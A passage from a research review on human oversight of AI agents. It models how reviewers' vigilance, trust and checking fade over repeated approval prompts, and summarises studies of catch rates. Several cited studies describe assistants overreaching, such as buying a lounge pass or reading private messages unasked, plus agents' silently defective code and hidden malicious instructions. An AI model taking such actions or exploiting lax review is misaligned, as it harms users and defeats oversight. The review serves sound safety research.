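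That head start is hard to interpret. If people lean towards agreeing before they look at the X-ray, the lean should be the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. In the fitted model, it was large for wrong verdicts but small for correct ones in the first experiment, and it reversed for correct ones in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that thresholds are hard to estimate when people make few errors, as they did with correct verdicts. The fitted starting point may also reflect something that happened while people were looking at the X-ray.

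Other work suggests that advice affects how people gather evidence. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of people who judge whether two aircraft will come too close, with or without an automated recommendation. The recommendation can make evidence build up faster for the answer it favours or suppress the evidence against that answer. People mostly showed suppression when the aid was no better than they were, and began to show faster build-up when it was better. Suppression would lower v for a reviewer facing a harmful request. The warning signs on the screen would count for less because the AI had recommended the action.

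*A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) also located people's preferences in the drift rate. In the study, 102 Colombian university students read 30 short imaginary situations in which someone needed guidance, and for each one moved a slider towards an AI, such as ChatGPT, or towards a human adviser. Evidence accumulated towards the AI at a mean rate of 1.26 on factual questions, and towards the human at 0.70 on personal questions. The starting point was almost exactly neutral, and caution differed only modestly between the two kinds of question.

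This task is very different from approval. The students chose whom to ask without seeing any advice, so they had no proposal to accept and no AI error to catch. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that the fast drift towards AI on factual questions may reflect reduced vigilance. The experiment had no correct answers to check the students' choices against, so the drift could equally reflect a clear and reasonable preference. The students' neutral starting point is also weak evidence that reviewers start neutral at an approval prompt, where the AI has already recommended one of the two answers.

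A belief about AI can change the drift rate even when there is no AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, falsely told 64 people that an AI was adjusting a letter-recognition task to suit them. People gathered information faster when they thought the AI was active. The belief appeared to help, which suggests that confidence in an AI does not always make people process evidence less well.

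*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, measuring over-trust through the starting point and looking for very short decision times. The experiments so far give no reason to look only at these two measures. Over-trust could also lower the drift rate, in which case a reviewer might take longer than usual and still approve.

### Timing a longer review: "Looks Fine to Me"

The experiments above involved quick judgments, but checking an agent's work can take minutes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 people as they worked with a coding agent on six short programming tasks in Python. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. In each task, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before submitting it. The code also had to pass automatic checks,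 but the experimenters warned participants that these covered only basic functionality.

The agent produced three kinds of code: correct code, code with a silent defect (it was wrong but passed the checks), and code that visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks, with one of each kind per round, and learned between rounds how their first three solutions had done.

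Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figures depend heavily on which defects the experimenters chose. It also rose with experience, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that people who gather more evidence catch more errors, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the 10.8 minutes include the time spent repairing the code and testing it again after finding the defect. The study's data don't show how much of the five-minute gap came before the discovery.

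Confidence was a much poorer guide than time. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught.

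Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of careful review. The clearest was time spent not typing, which made up 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on missed ones. Participants may have been reading or thinking then. The amount of typing and mouse movement, adjusted for task length, did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. A system that judged reviewers by their activity could therefore mistake the most careful ones for idle.

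Eye movements gave an inconsistent signal. Across all participants, eyes settled on fewer points per minute when people resolved a defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who caught one defect and missed another. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not differ reliably between the two outcomes.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). These figures come from 12 people and only six people, respectively. If the effect of the failure had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, its level when the silent defect came before the visible failure. It fell far below that, so chance probably explains part of the gap, although a difference remained after adjusting for task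 difficulty. Showing how quickly vigilance fades would take a larger study. This matters for approval steps because, when harm is rare, almost every harmful request follows a long run of acceptable ones.

### Why more time does not always mean better evidence

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. The extra checking helped only if it could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

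Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30, and fixed the code in 26. They resolved two more defects by reading and editing the code directly. A reviewer at an approval step can reject a request without knowing how to repair it, so recognising the defect is enough. By that standard, participants caught at least 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%.

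The improvement in the second round came from better checks. The share of tasks with some extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, while the share in which participants recognised the defect through a relevant check rose from 31% to 54%. In the drift-diffusion model, this looks like a higher v, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not fit the model. Practice and suspicion may both have contributed. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after failing a first-round task and suspecting a trap.

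The model also shows why useless checks can take a long time. If a check gives the same result for good and bad code, v is zero and the marker moves only at random. A reviewer who starts halfway then approves half of all harmful requests, however much evidence they require. Doubling a from 2 to 4 raises the mean decision time from 1 unit to 4 and leaves the miss rate at 50%. With weak evidence, extra time helps a little. At v = 0.2, the same doubling raises the mean time from 0.99 to 3.8 and lowers the miss rate from 40% to 31%.

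Results from other tasks also show that slow decisions are not necessarily careful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when an AI gave extremely persuasive explanations, with no corresponding change in overall accuracy. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected the AI's advice more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, with no clear sign that they were better at telling the two apart. A head start towards accepting advice would produce this pattern, because rejection would then take longer whether or not it was correct.

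Response times logged in real work are also hard to interpret because they often include waiting as well as reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their response times rose 3.5-fold, but they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines and approved more of the code. Requests probably spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. An organisation that saw only the response times might have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more careful.

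### What an organisation can infer from response times

Very short approval times are the easiest to interpret because they show that the reviewer could not have read the request. The cut-off should depend on the request, since two seconds is too short to read a long script but may be enough for a one-line command. A longer time shows only that the reviewer had enough time to read the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly lists approval time alongside rejection rates and checks on the quality of sampled reviews as evidence of effective human approval.

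Fitting the full drift-diffusion model requires much more data. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019) show in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* that the model cannot be tested with only an average choice rate and an average decision time, because some version of it can match any such pair. A proper test needs the whole distribution of decision times. The software team could not get this from its ordinary logs for harmful requests, which are rare and unlabelled, so it would again need many test requests with known answers.

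Real requests also vary more than the worked example allows. According to *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, variation in the drift rate from one decision to the next can make wrong answers slower than correct ones. Some harmful requests are much harder to recognise than others, and a reviewer may take a long time over a hard one and still approve it. A head start towards approval makes wrong approvals fast, so these slow mistakes could hide it.

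The diffusion model may not suit long reviews. *The diffusion model visualizer* describes it as a tool for relatively fast choices between two options, often made under time pressure. A developer checking a large change makes a series of decisions about which files to read, what to test and whether the results make sense, and may also stop to answer a message. The total time combines all of these, so a single drift rate fitted to a ten-minute review would have no clear meaning. The distinction between evidence, bias and caution is still useful when interviewing a reviewer or watching one work.

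Even findings about long reviews may not transfer to permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about both. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. The people in "Looks Fine to Me" were checking finished code, so their detection rates and times are weak evidence of how they would treat a request to delete a folder.

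Organisations sometimes respond to fast approvals by disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds. The delay gives reviewers time to gather evidence if they spend it reading. If they look at another window until the button works, the delay only adds to non-decision time, and the catch rate stays the same. The delay also makes the logs less informative, because someone who would have approved after one second now appears to have taken ten.

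Colonoscopy offers an imperfect precedent for a minimum review time. During the procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel while withdrawing a camera. According to *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, several studies found that doctors who averaged at least six minutes detected more adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Professional societies adopted six minutes as a minimum, and American guidelines raised the recommended average to eight in 2024. But careful doctors may simply take longer, so this association does not show that a hurried doctor would find more if forced to slow down. The precedent is even weaker for permission prompts, because a developer waiting for a button may not be looking at the request, whereas the doctor has the bowel on screen throughout the withdrawal.

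## Adding attention and trust: how checking changes over many approvals

A developer who reads the day's first approval prompt carefully may accept the hundredth without reading it. The models described so far can't represent this change because they treat each decision separately. Over many requests, the reviewer's attention may fade, harmful requests may be so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them, and the reviewer may conclude from the AI's good record that it no longer needs checking. Trust also creates a feedback loop, because the AI's record affects how much the reviewer checks, and that checking affects which of the AI's mistakes get through or are ever discovered.

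### Loss of vigilance during a session

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. On Mackworth's simulated radar display, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

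Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals over time. People might become less able to tell signals from other events (lower d′), demand more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), or have lapses of attention. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the change to the criterion and the other to d′. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that the question remains open partly because many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate d′ or the criterion reliably.

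Recent experiments mostly suggest that vigilance declines because of attention lapses and a change in the response criterion. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of a vigilance task. They found decisive evidence of more attention lapses, strong evidence of a higher criterion and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, found the same two main causes. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, also found a loss of sensitivity, so some tasks may cause one.

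The most popular theory of why vigilance declines holds that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises this theory as qualitative and vague at best. A computational model has to specify how each response comes about, so its predictions can be compared with real responses. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* describes one such model, in which an attentive observer estimates the position of a probe on a display and compares it with two cutoffs, one on each side of the midpoint, while an inattentive observer guesses. In the model fitted to people's responses, the decline in vigilance came from stricter cutoffs, more lapses of attention and a change in how people guessed.

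The same idea carries over to an approval step. A reviewer whose mind has wandered will probably click "approve", since that is the right answer to almost every request. In that case:

catch rate = (1 − lapse rate) × catch rate when attentive

Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 16% of acceptable ones. If the reviewer has a lapse on one request in ten, the two rates fall to 76% and 14%. The signal detection formulas would then give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.2, as if the reviewer had become less able and more lenient. Klein and Feltmate point out that lapses are hard to distinguish from this combination.

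Lapses also cap the catch rate. Someone who lapses on one request in ten cannot catch more than 90% of harmful requests, however obvious the danger is. The software team that needed to catch 99% would need reviewers who lapse on fewer than one request in 100.

The laboratory figures for the speed of the decline do not apply directly to approval steps. Mackworth's observers missed a signal if they looked away, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the reviewer and waits for an answer. Still, in a test that the next section describes, reviewers also caught less as a session of agent prompts went on.

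*Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that the criterion may become stricter because people begin a session expecting more signals than appear, then adjust as they learn how rare the signals are. Even a rested reviewer would make this adjustment.

### Why people miss rare targets more often

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

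Wolfe and colleagues documented the effect in visual search in 2005 and 2007, and others have found it in people reading medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in people who label blood-cell images to train AI systems. The labellers had to pick out blasts, which are cancerous cells, from normal white blood cells.

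Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment with university students. In the condition with the fewest blasts, 10% of the images showed one. The students knew this, and they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more. When people work independently and each catches fewer than half the targets, a majority vote catches even fewer. For example, if three people each catch 49%, their majority vote catches 48.5%. An approval step where any single reviewer can reject a request would avoid this problem. But if the rarity of bad requests makes every reviewer lenient in the same way, a second reviewer will catch fewer of the first one's misses than if their errors were independent.

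The field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. On the remaining images, participants learned whether they had been right, and the experimenters varied the share that showed blasts. When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and wrongly reported a blast in about 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the images without feedback, although the share of blasts there was still 20%. People's decisions therefore depended on how common blasts seemed from the feedback, as well as on how common they actually were.

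Labellers can miss many blasts without being careless. The midpoints of those ranges imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.4. When 20% of images show blasts, a person with this d′ would maximise the share of correct answers by using a criterion of about 0.9, and would miss about 58% of the blasts. Half of the participants gave yes-or-no answers, and their prizes depended on accuracy, so they missed fewer blasts than their incentives favoured. The other half gave probabilities. When Epping and colleagues corrected these for each person's systematic errors, the miss rate rose to about 60% and the false alarm rate fell to about 3%, close to the accuracy-maximising result.

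This is the "sluggish beta" from the signal detection experiments, and it helps the organisation because people under-adjust to rarity. They still adjust enough to miss a third or more of the targets. Scoring reviewers on accuracy would encourage them to miss even more, and at an approval step a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm.

The labellers saw far more targets than a typical reviewer does. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the base rate is 100 times lower than in the students' hardest condition, and we cannot tell from these experiments how many such requests reviewers would miss. The labellers also had no AI recommendations, whereas someone reviewing an AI's requests learns about the AI as well as the base rate.

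### How trust follows the AI's record

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray began to measure how trust in automation changes over time. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. After a fault, their trust fell over several trials. How they divided the work depended on their trust in the controllers combined with their confidence in their own manual control.

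*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises the findings of experiments of this kind. Trust after one interaction depends on trust before it. A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, and trust settles as people gain experience with the same system. In one 60-trial experiment, trust rose a little each time a pump worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) turns these findings into a formula. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two running totals, α and β. Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. Average trust is then:

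trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Suppose both totals start at 1, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 10. After 98 successes, trust is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. One failure lowers it to 99 ÷ 110, or 0.90, and the AI then needs 990 more successes to restore it to 0.99. If a failure had the same weight as a success, trust would fall only to 0.98 and 99 successes would restore it.

The weights differ from person to person, so modellers have to fit the model to each reviewer. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used the same kind of model for people working with an automated threat detector and found three distinct patterns of trust over time. A team's average trust curve could therefore describe few of its members.

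When an automated check flags suspicious requests, the reviewer learns separately how much to trust a flag and how much to trust that an unflagged request is safe. Wickens and Colcombe review evidence that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, while missed threats make them less willing to rely on the absence of one. A reviewer who has seen fifty false flags may dismiss the next one and still assume every unflagged request is safe.

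These models assume that people know whether the automation succeeded. A pump visibly works or fails, but a reviewer who approves a harmful command may never hear about it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this problem with users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only by verifying. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is.

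### A simple model of checking

The following model connects the AI's error rate, the reviewer's belief about it and the amount of checking. The reviewer checks a request carefully only if:

believed base rate × catch chance × loss > cost of checking

The catch chance is the probability that a careful check reveals a harmful request. The loss is how much the reviewer loses by missing a harmful request. The left side is therefore the expected loss that a check prevents.

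The reviewer starts with no idea of the base rate and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n requests with no sign of harm, the believed base rate is:

believed base rate = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This is the Beta model of trust with both totals starting at 1 and each success adding 1. After n successes and no failures, trust is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and the believed base rate is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

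Suppose that a careful check takes two minutes and catches 80% of harmful requests, and that each miss takes the reviewer 500 minutes to repair. A check is worthwhile if the believed base rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. The believed rate, 1 ÷ (n + 2), falls to that level after about 198 clean approvals. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would reach that point in two days.

If the true base rate is 1%, this reviewer should keep checking, because each check takes two minutes and saves four on average. But about 20% of reviewers would catch nothing harmful in their first 198 requests and stop by mistake. They could then discover the mistake only if the harm became visible elsewhere. If they counted each unchecked approval as another success, their estimate of the risk would keep falling.

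A visible failure can restart checking. If one occurs after 198 clean approvals and the reviewer gives it the same weight as a success, checking is worthwhile for about 200 more requests. If the reviewer gives it ten times the weight, checking is worthwhile for about 2,000 more. Both periods are much longer than the brief rise in scrutiny that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure, so real reviewers may forget failures faster than the modelled reviewer does.

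Suppose the organisation installs a better AI. Harmful requests fall from 1% to 0.1%, and reviewers respond by carefully checking 10% of requests instead of 80%. The table assumes that a careful check catches 80% of harmful requests and that every unchecked harmful request gets through.

| | Harmful requests per 100,000 | Share of requests checked carefully | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
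| Original AI | 1,000 | 80% | 360 |
| Better AI, same checking | 100 | 80% | 36 |
| Better AI, less checking | 100 | 10% | 92 |

The AI makes one-tenth as many errors, but harm falls only about fourfold, from 360 to 92. A smaller improvement could increase harm. If the AI's errors halved and the reviewers stopped checking, all 500 harmful requests would get through, compared with 360 before. With these figures, a better AI is certain to reduce harm only if it cuts errors by a factor of more than 2.8.

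*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result by letting workers choose how long to check. It predicts that a better AI will not reduce the rate at which errors escape, as long as workers judge the AI's error rate correctly and some checking is still worthwhile. For example, suppose each minute of checking halves the chance that harm remains unnoticed, and a miss again counts as 500 lost minutes. The reviewer should stop when the remaining chance is about 0.3%, because another minute of checking would then save less than a minute on average. This takes 1.8 minutes at a base rate of 1% and 0.8 minutes at 0.5%. About 0.3% of requests cause harm in both cases, so the better AI saves the reviewer a minute per request but doesn't reduce harm. Further improvement reduces harm only once the base rate falls below 0.3% and the reviewer stops checking.

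*Counting the Bandages* tests some of its other predictions on AI reviewers, but the prediction about escaped errors still needs to be tested on people. In that experiment, people would need to review the work of several AIs with different known error rates.

Colleagues could strengthen the loop. In Biswas's simulation, seeing others accept AI answers unchecked made users more inclined to do the same, which raised an index of harm from unchecked wrong answers from about 0.3 to 0.51. But Biswas assumed the strength of this imitation, so the simulation shows that carelessness could spread through a team this way but doesn't estimate how often it does.

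### Which parts of the model are measured

Experiments support the direction of several effects in the model, but not the numbers in the worked example.

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lapses increase during a session | Measured in laboratory vigilance tasks |
| People miss a larger share of rare targets | Measured, but mostly at base rates well above one in 1,000 |
| Trust rises slowly after successes and drops faster after failures | Measured through people's ratings in simulated tasks |
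| The believed base rate is 1 ÷ (n + 2) | Assumed |
| The reviewer checks only when the expected benefit is higher than the cost | Assumed |
| A catch chance of 80%, a cost of 2 and a loss of 500 | Chosen for illustration |
| Careful checking falls from 80% to 10% of requests | Chosen for illustration |

The formula for the believed base rate is the least well-supported part of the model. It assumes that reviewers start out believing half of all requests are harmful, which few developers would. A reviewer who began with the equivalent of 98 clean approvals from an earlier tool would stop checking after 100 requests instead of 198. The formula also treats trust as a belief about the base rate, whereas people in the experiments reported how much they trusted a machine. Finally, it counts each clean result as full evidence, although a check that misses 20% of harmful requests provides slightly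 less.

The catch chance may also fall as harm becomes rarer. Because of the prevalence effect, even a reviewer who still checks carefully may catch less than 80% of the harmful requests they check. With only 10% of requests checked, this would barely change the 92 misses in the table. But if an organisation kept reviewers carefully checking 80% of requests, and they caught only half of the harmful ones they checked, they would miss 60 per 100,000 requests instead of 36.

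The model can be useful even if people don't perform the cost calculation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a simple neural network to reproduce reduced monitoring and the effect of varying the automation's reliability. Habit might therefore produce much the same decline. Whether the cause is habit or calculation matters when an organisation tries to reverse the decline, because a reviewer acting from habit may not respond to a change in costs.

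### Is it rational to stop checking?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that the word "complacent", which people commonly use for a reviewer who stops checking, blames the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*.

They argue that because attention is limited, an operator with several instruments to watch should look least often at the one that seldom fails. Even with the best schedule, the operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that instrument fails, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

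The model supports Moray and Inagaki's point that a reviewer who rarely checks is not necessarily complacent. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a two-minute check saves the reviewer an average of only 0.4 minutes, so even a reviewer who knew the exact base rate would stop checking. Reviewers with other work have more reason to stop, because each check interrupts that work, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency mainly where tasks compete for attention.

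But a choice that is rational for the reviewer can be bad for the organisation. Suppose the same harmful request would cost the organisation 50,000 minutes of work, 100 times what it costs the reviewer. A check is then worth 40 minutes to the organisation, which would want the reviewer to keep checking until the base rate fell below one in 20,000. When the base rate is between one in 200 and one in 20,000, the reviewer and the organisation disagree about whether to check, even though both have calculated correctly.

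The reviewer's beliefs can also be wrong. A clean record is weak evidence about an AI whose developer has just updated it, or about an attacker who waits for reviewers to relax. Aerossurance describes a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, when railway workers walked back to their site after lunch while trains were still running. Because they had made the same walk earlier without incident, they assumed it would be safe again, although the risk had not changed.

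Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises, proposed replacing "complacency" with two questions: whether people perceive a risk, and whether they tolerate it. In the model, perception corresponds to the believed base rate and tolerance to the loss. If reviewers underestimate the risk, the organisation can show them the harmful requests that they and others have missed. If they know the risk and accept it because the damage falls on someone else, better information will not help, so the organisation has to make checking easier or give them more reason to do it.

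Giving reviewers more reason to check becomes harder as the AI improves. With a 1% base rate, the reviewer in the example will check if a miss loses them more than 250 minutes. At 0.1%, the figure is 2,500 minutes, or about a week of full-time work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. A heavy penalty for misses makes careful reading worthwhile, but it could also encourage reviewers to reject anything unfamiliar, which is quicker.

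## Starting estimates: how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

A designer who has not tested any reviewers has to start with a catch rate measured in people who did a similar job. Published rates run from about 5% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers asked people to judge and what they counted as a catch, though reviewers also differ in skill. A designer therefore needs to know how a rate was measured before using it.

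### One dangerous command in a coding session

The closest match to an agent's approval step is a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful.

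The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers stopped. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

The figure is based on so many people that chance in who took part has little effect on it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is much less certain that other reviewers would perform similarly on other commands.

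Developers at work might catch a larger or smaller share of dangerous commands than the testers did. Some testers may have approved the planted command because the study environment contained nothing they cared about that it could damage. However, that command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real harmful request may look like the natural next step in a task. Dangerous commands were also more common in the study than they usually are in practice, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. Even in a session of 100 prompts, one dangerous command is ten times the base rate of one in 1,000. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

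Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much reviewers differ. Perhaps everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. Choosing reviewers carefully would make a big difference only in the second case. The testers' programming experience is also unclear, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in the chart's caption.

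Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It designed the comparison and published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, readily accepted that constant prompts wear people down, but wanted independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that the product resists malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads.

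Data from real use are consistent with weak review but do not provide a second catch rate. Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see, and many also avoid prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages exclude harmful actions that reviewers stopped. Developers who kept manual approval may also have been doing different work.

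A designer who uses the 13.6% figure should therefore apply it only to actions that produce a prompt. If a quarter of sessions skip prompts and those sessions contain a quarter of the harmful actions, reviewers catch about 10% of all harmful actions.

### What the missing false alarm rate hides

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected acceptable commands, so their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are unknown. If we assume, for illustration, that their false alarm rate matches the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject, d′ is about 0.8 and c is about 1.5. Reviewers with these values are poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and need strong evidence before they reject anything.

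The result depends heavily on the borrowed figure.

| Assumed false alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Ordinary users wrongly reject at most about 3% of acceptable requests, because the 3% figure includes every rejection, whether the request was harmful or not. But the testers were different people working on different commands, and they may have rejected more or fewer. If d′ is roughly 0.8, making these reviewers stricter would also make them reject many more acceptable commands. With a neutral criterion, they would catch about 65% of dangerous commands and wrongly reject about 35% of acceptable ones.

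Without the false alarm rate, we also can't tell why the catch rate fell during a session. Suppose the false alarm rate was 3% early on. If it was still 3% after 50 prompts, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and the testers had become worse at recognising danger. If it dropped to 0.5%, d′ stayed the same, and the testers had only begun to demand more evidence. The testers may instead have begun approving about 70% of the prompts without reading them, which would have lowered the false alarm rate to about 0.9%.

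Anthropic would need to know the false alarm rate at each point in the session to choose between these explanations. Measuring it precisely enough would take a lot of data, because reviewers would reject about five of every 1,000 acceptable prompts if they were demanding stricter evidence and about nine if they were losing attention.

The fall might not be entirely due to time, either. Each tester met one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have worked faster or given the agent larger tasks. A designer can still use 5% as a cautious value for developers who answer dozens of prompts in a sitting, because it reflects how such people performed, whatever the cause.

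### Ordinary users and an assistant that oversteps

People who don't write software will also have to approve what agents do with their email, money and files. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 of them. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. Eleven actions were needed for the tasks the user had assigned. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

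Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, let eight necessary ones through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

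| Design | Participants | Overreach prompts that users approved | Overreach blocked by the user or a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| User sets rules first | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant made its request, and then they usually approved it. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

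Before the simulation, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted a participant to approve an action for which they had answered "never". They still approved it in 24 of those cases.

The 67% approval rate is partly due to which prompts this group saw. Some users had set "never" rules, which automatically blocked 31 actions, so the remaining prompts went to people who had not set such a rule for the action in question. This can't explain the group's lower overall protection, because the last column of the table also counts the automatic blocks. After adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Its difference from the group with the model was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction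 for multiple comparisons.

The users in Yan's study who decided on every action give the most useful starting value, because their false alarm rate is known. They let 94.1% of the necessary actions go ahead and wrongly rejected the other 5.9%. With a catch rate of 60%, this implies a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. These users seem to have been better than Anthropic's testers at recognising bad requests and readier to reject them, though the testers' values rest on a borrowed figure.

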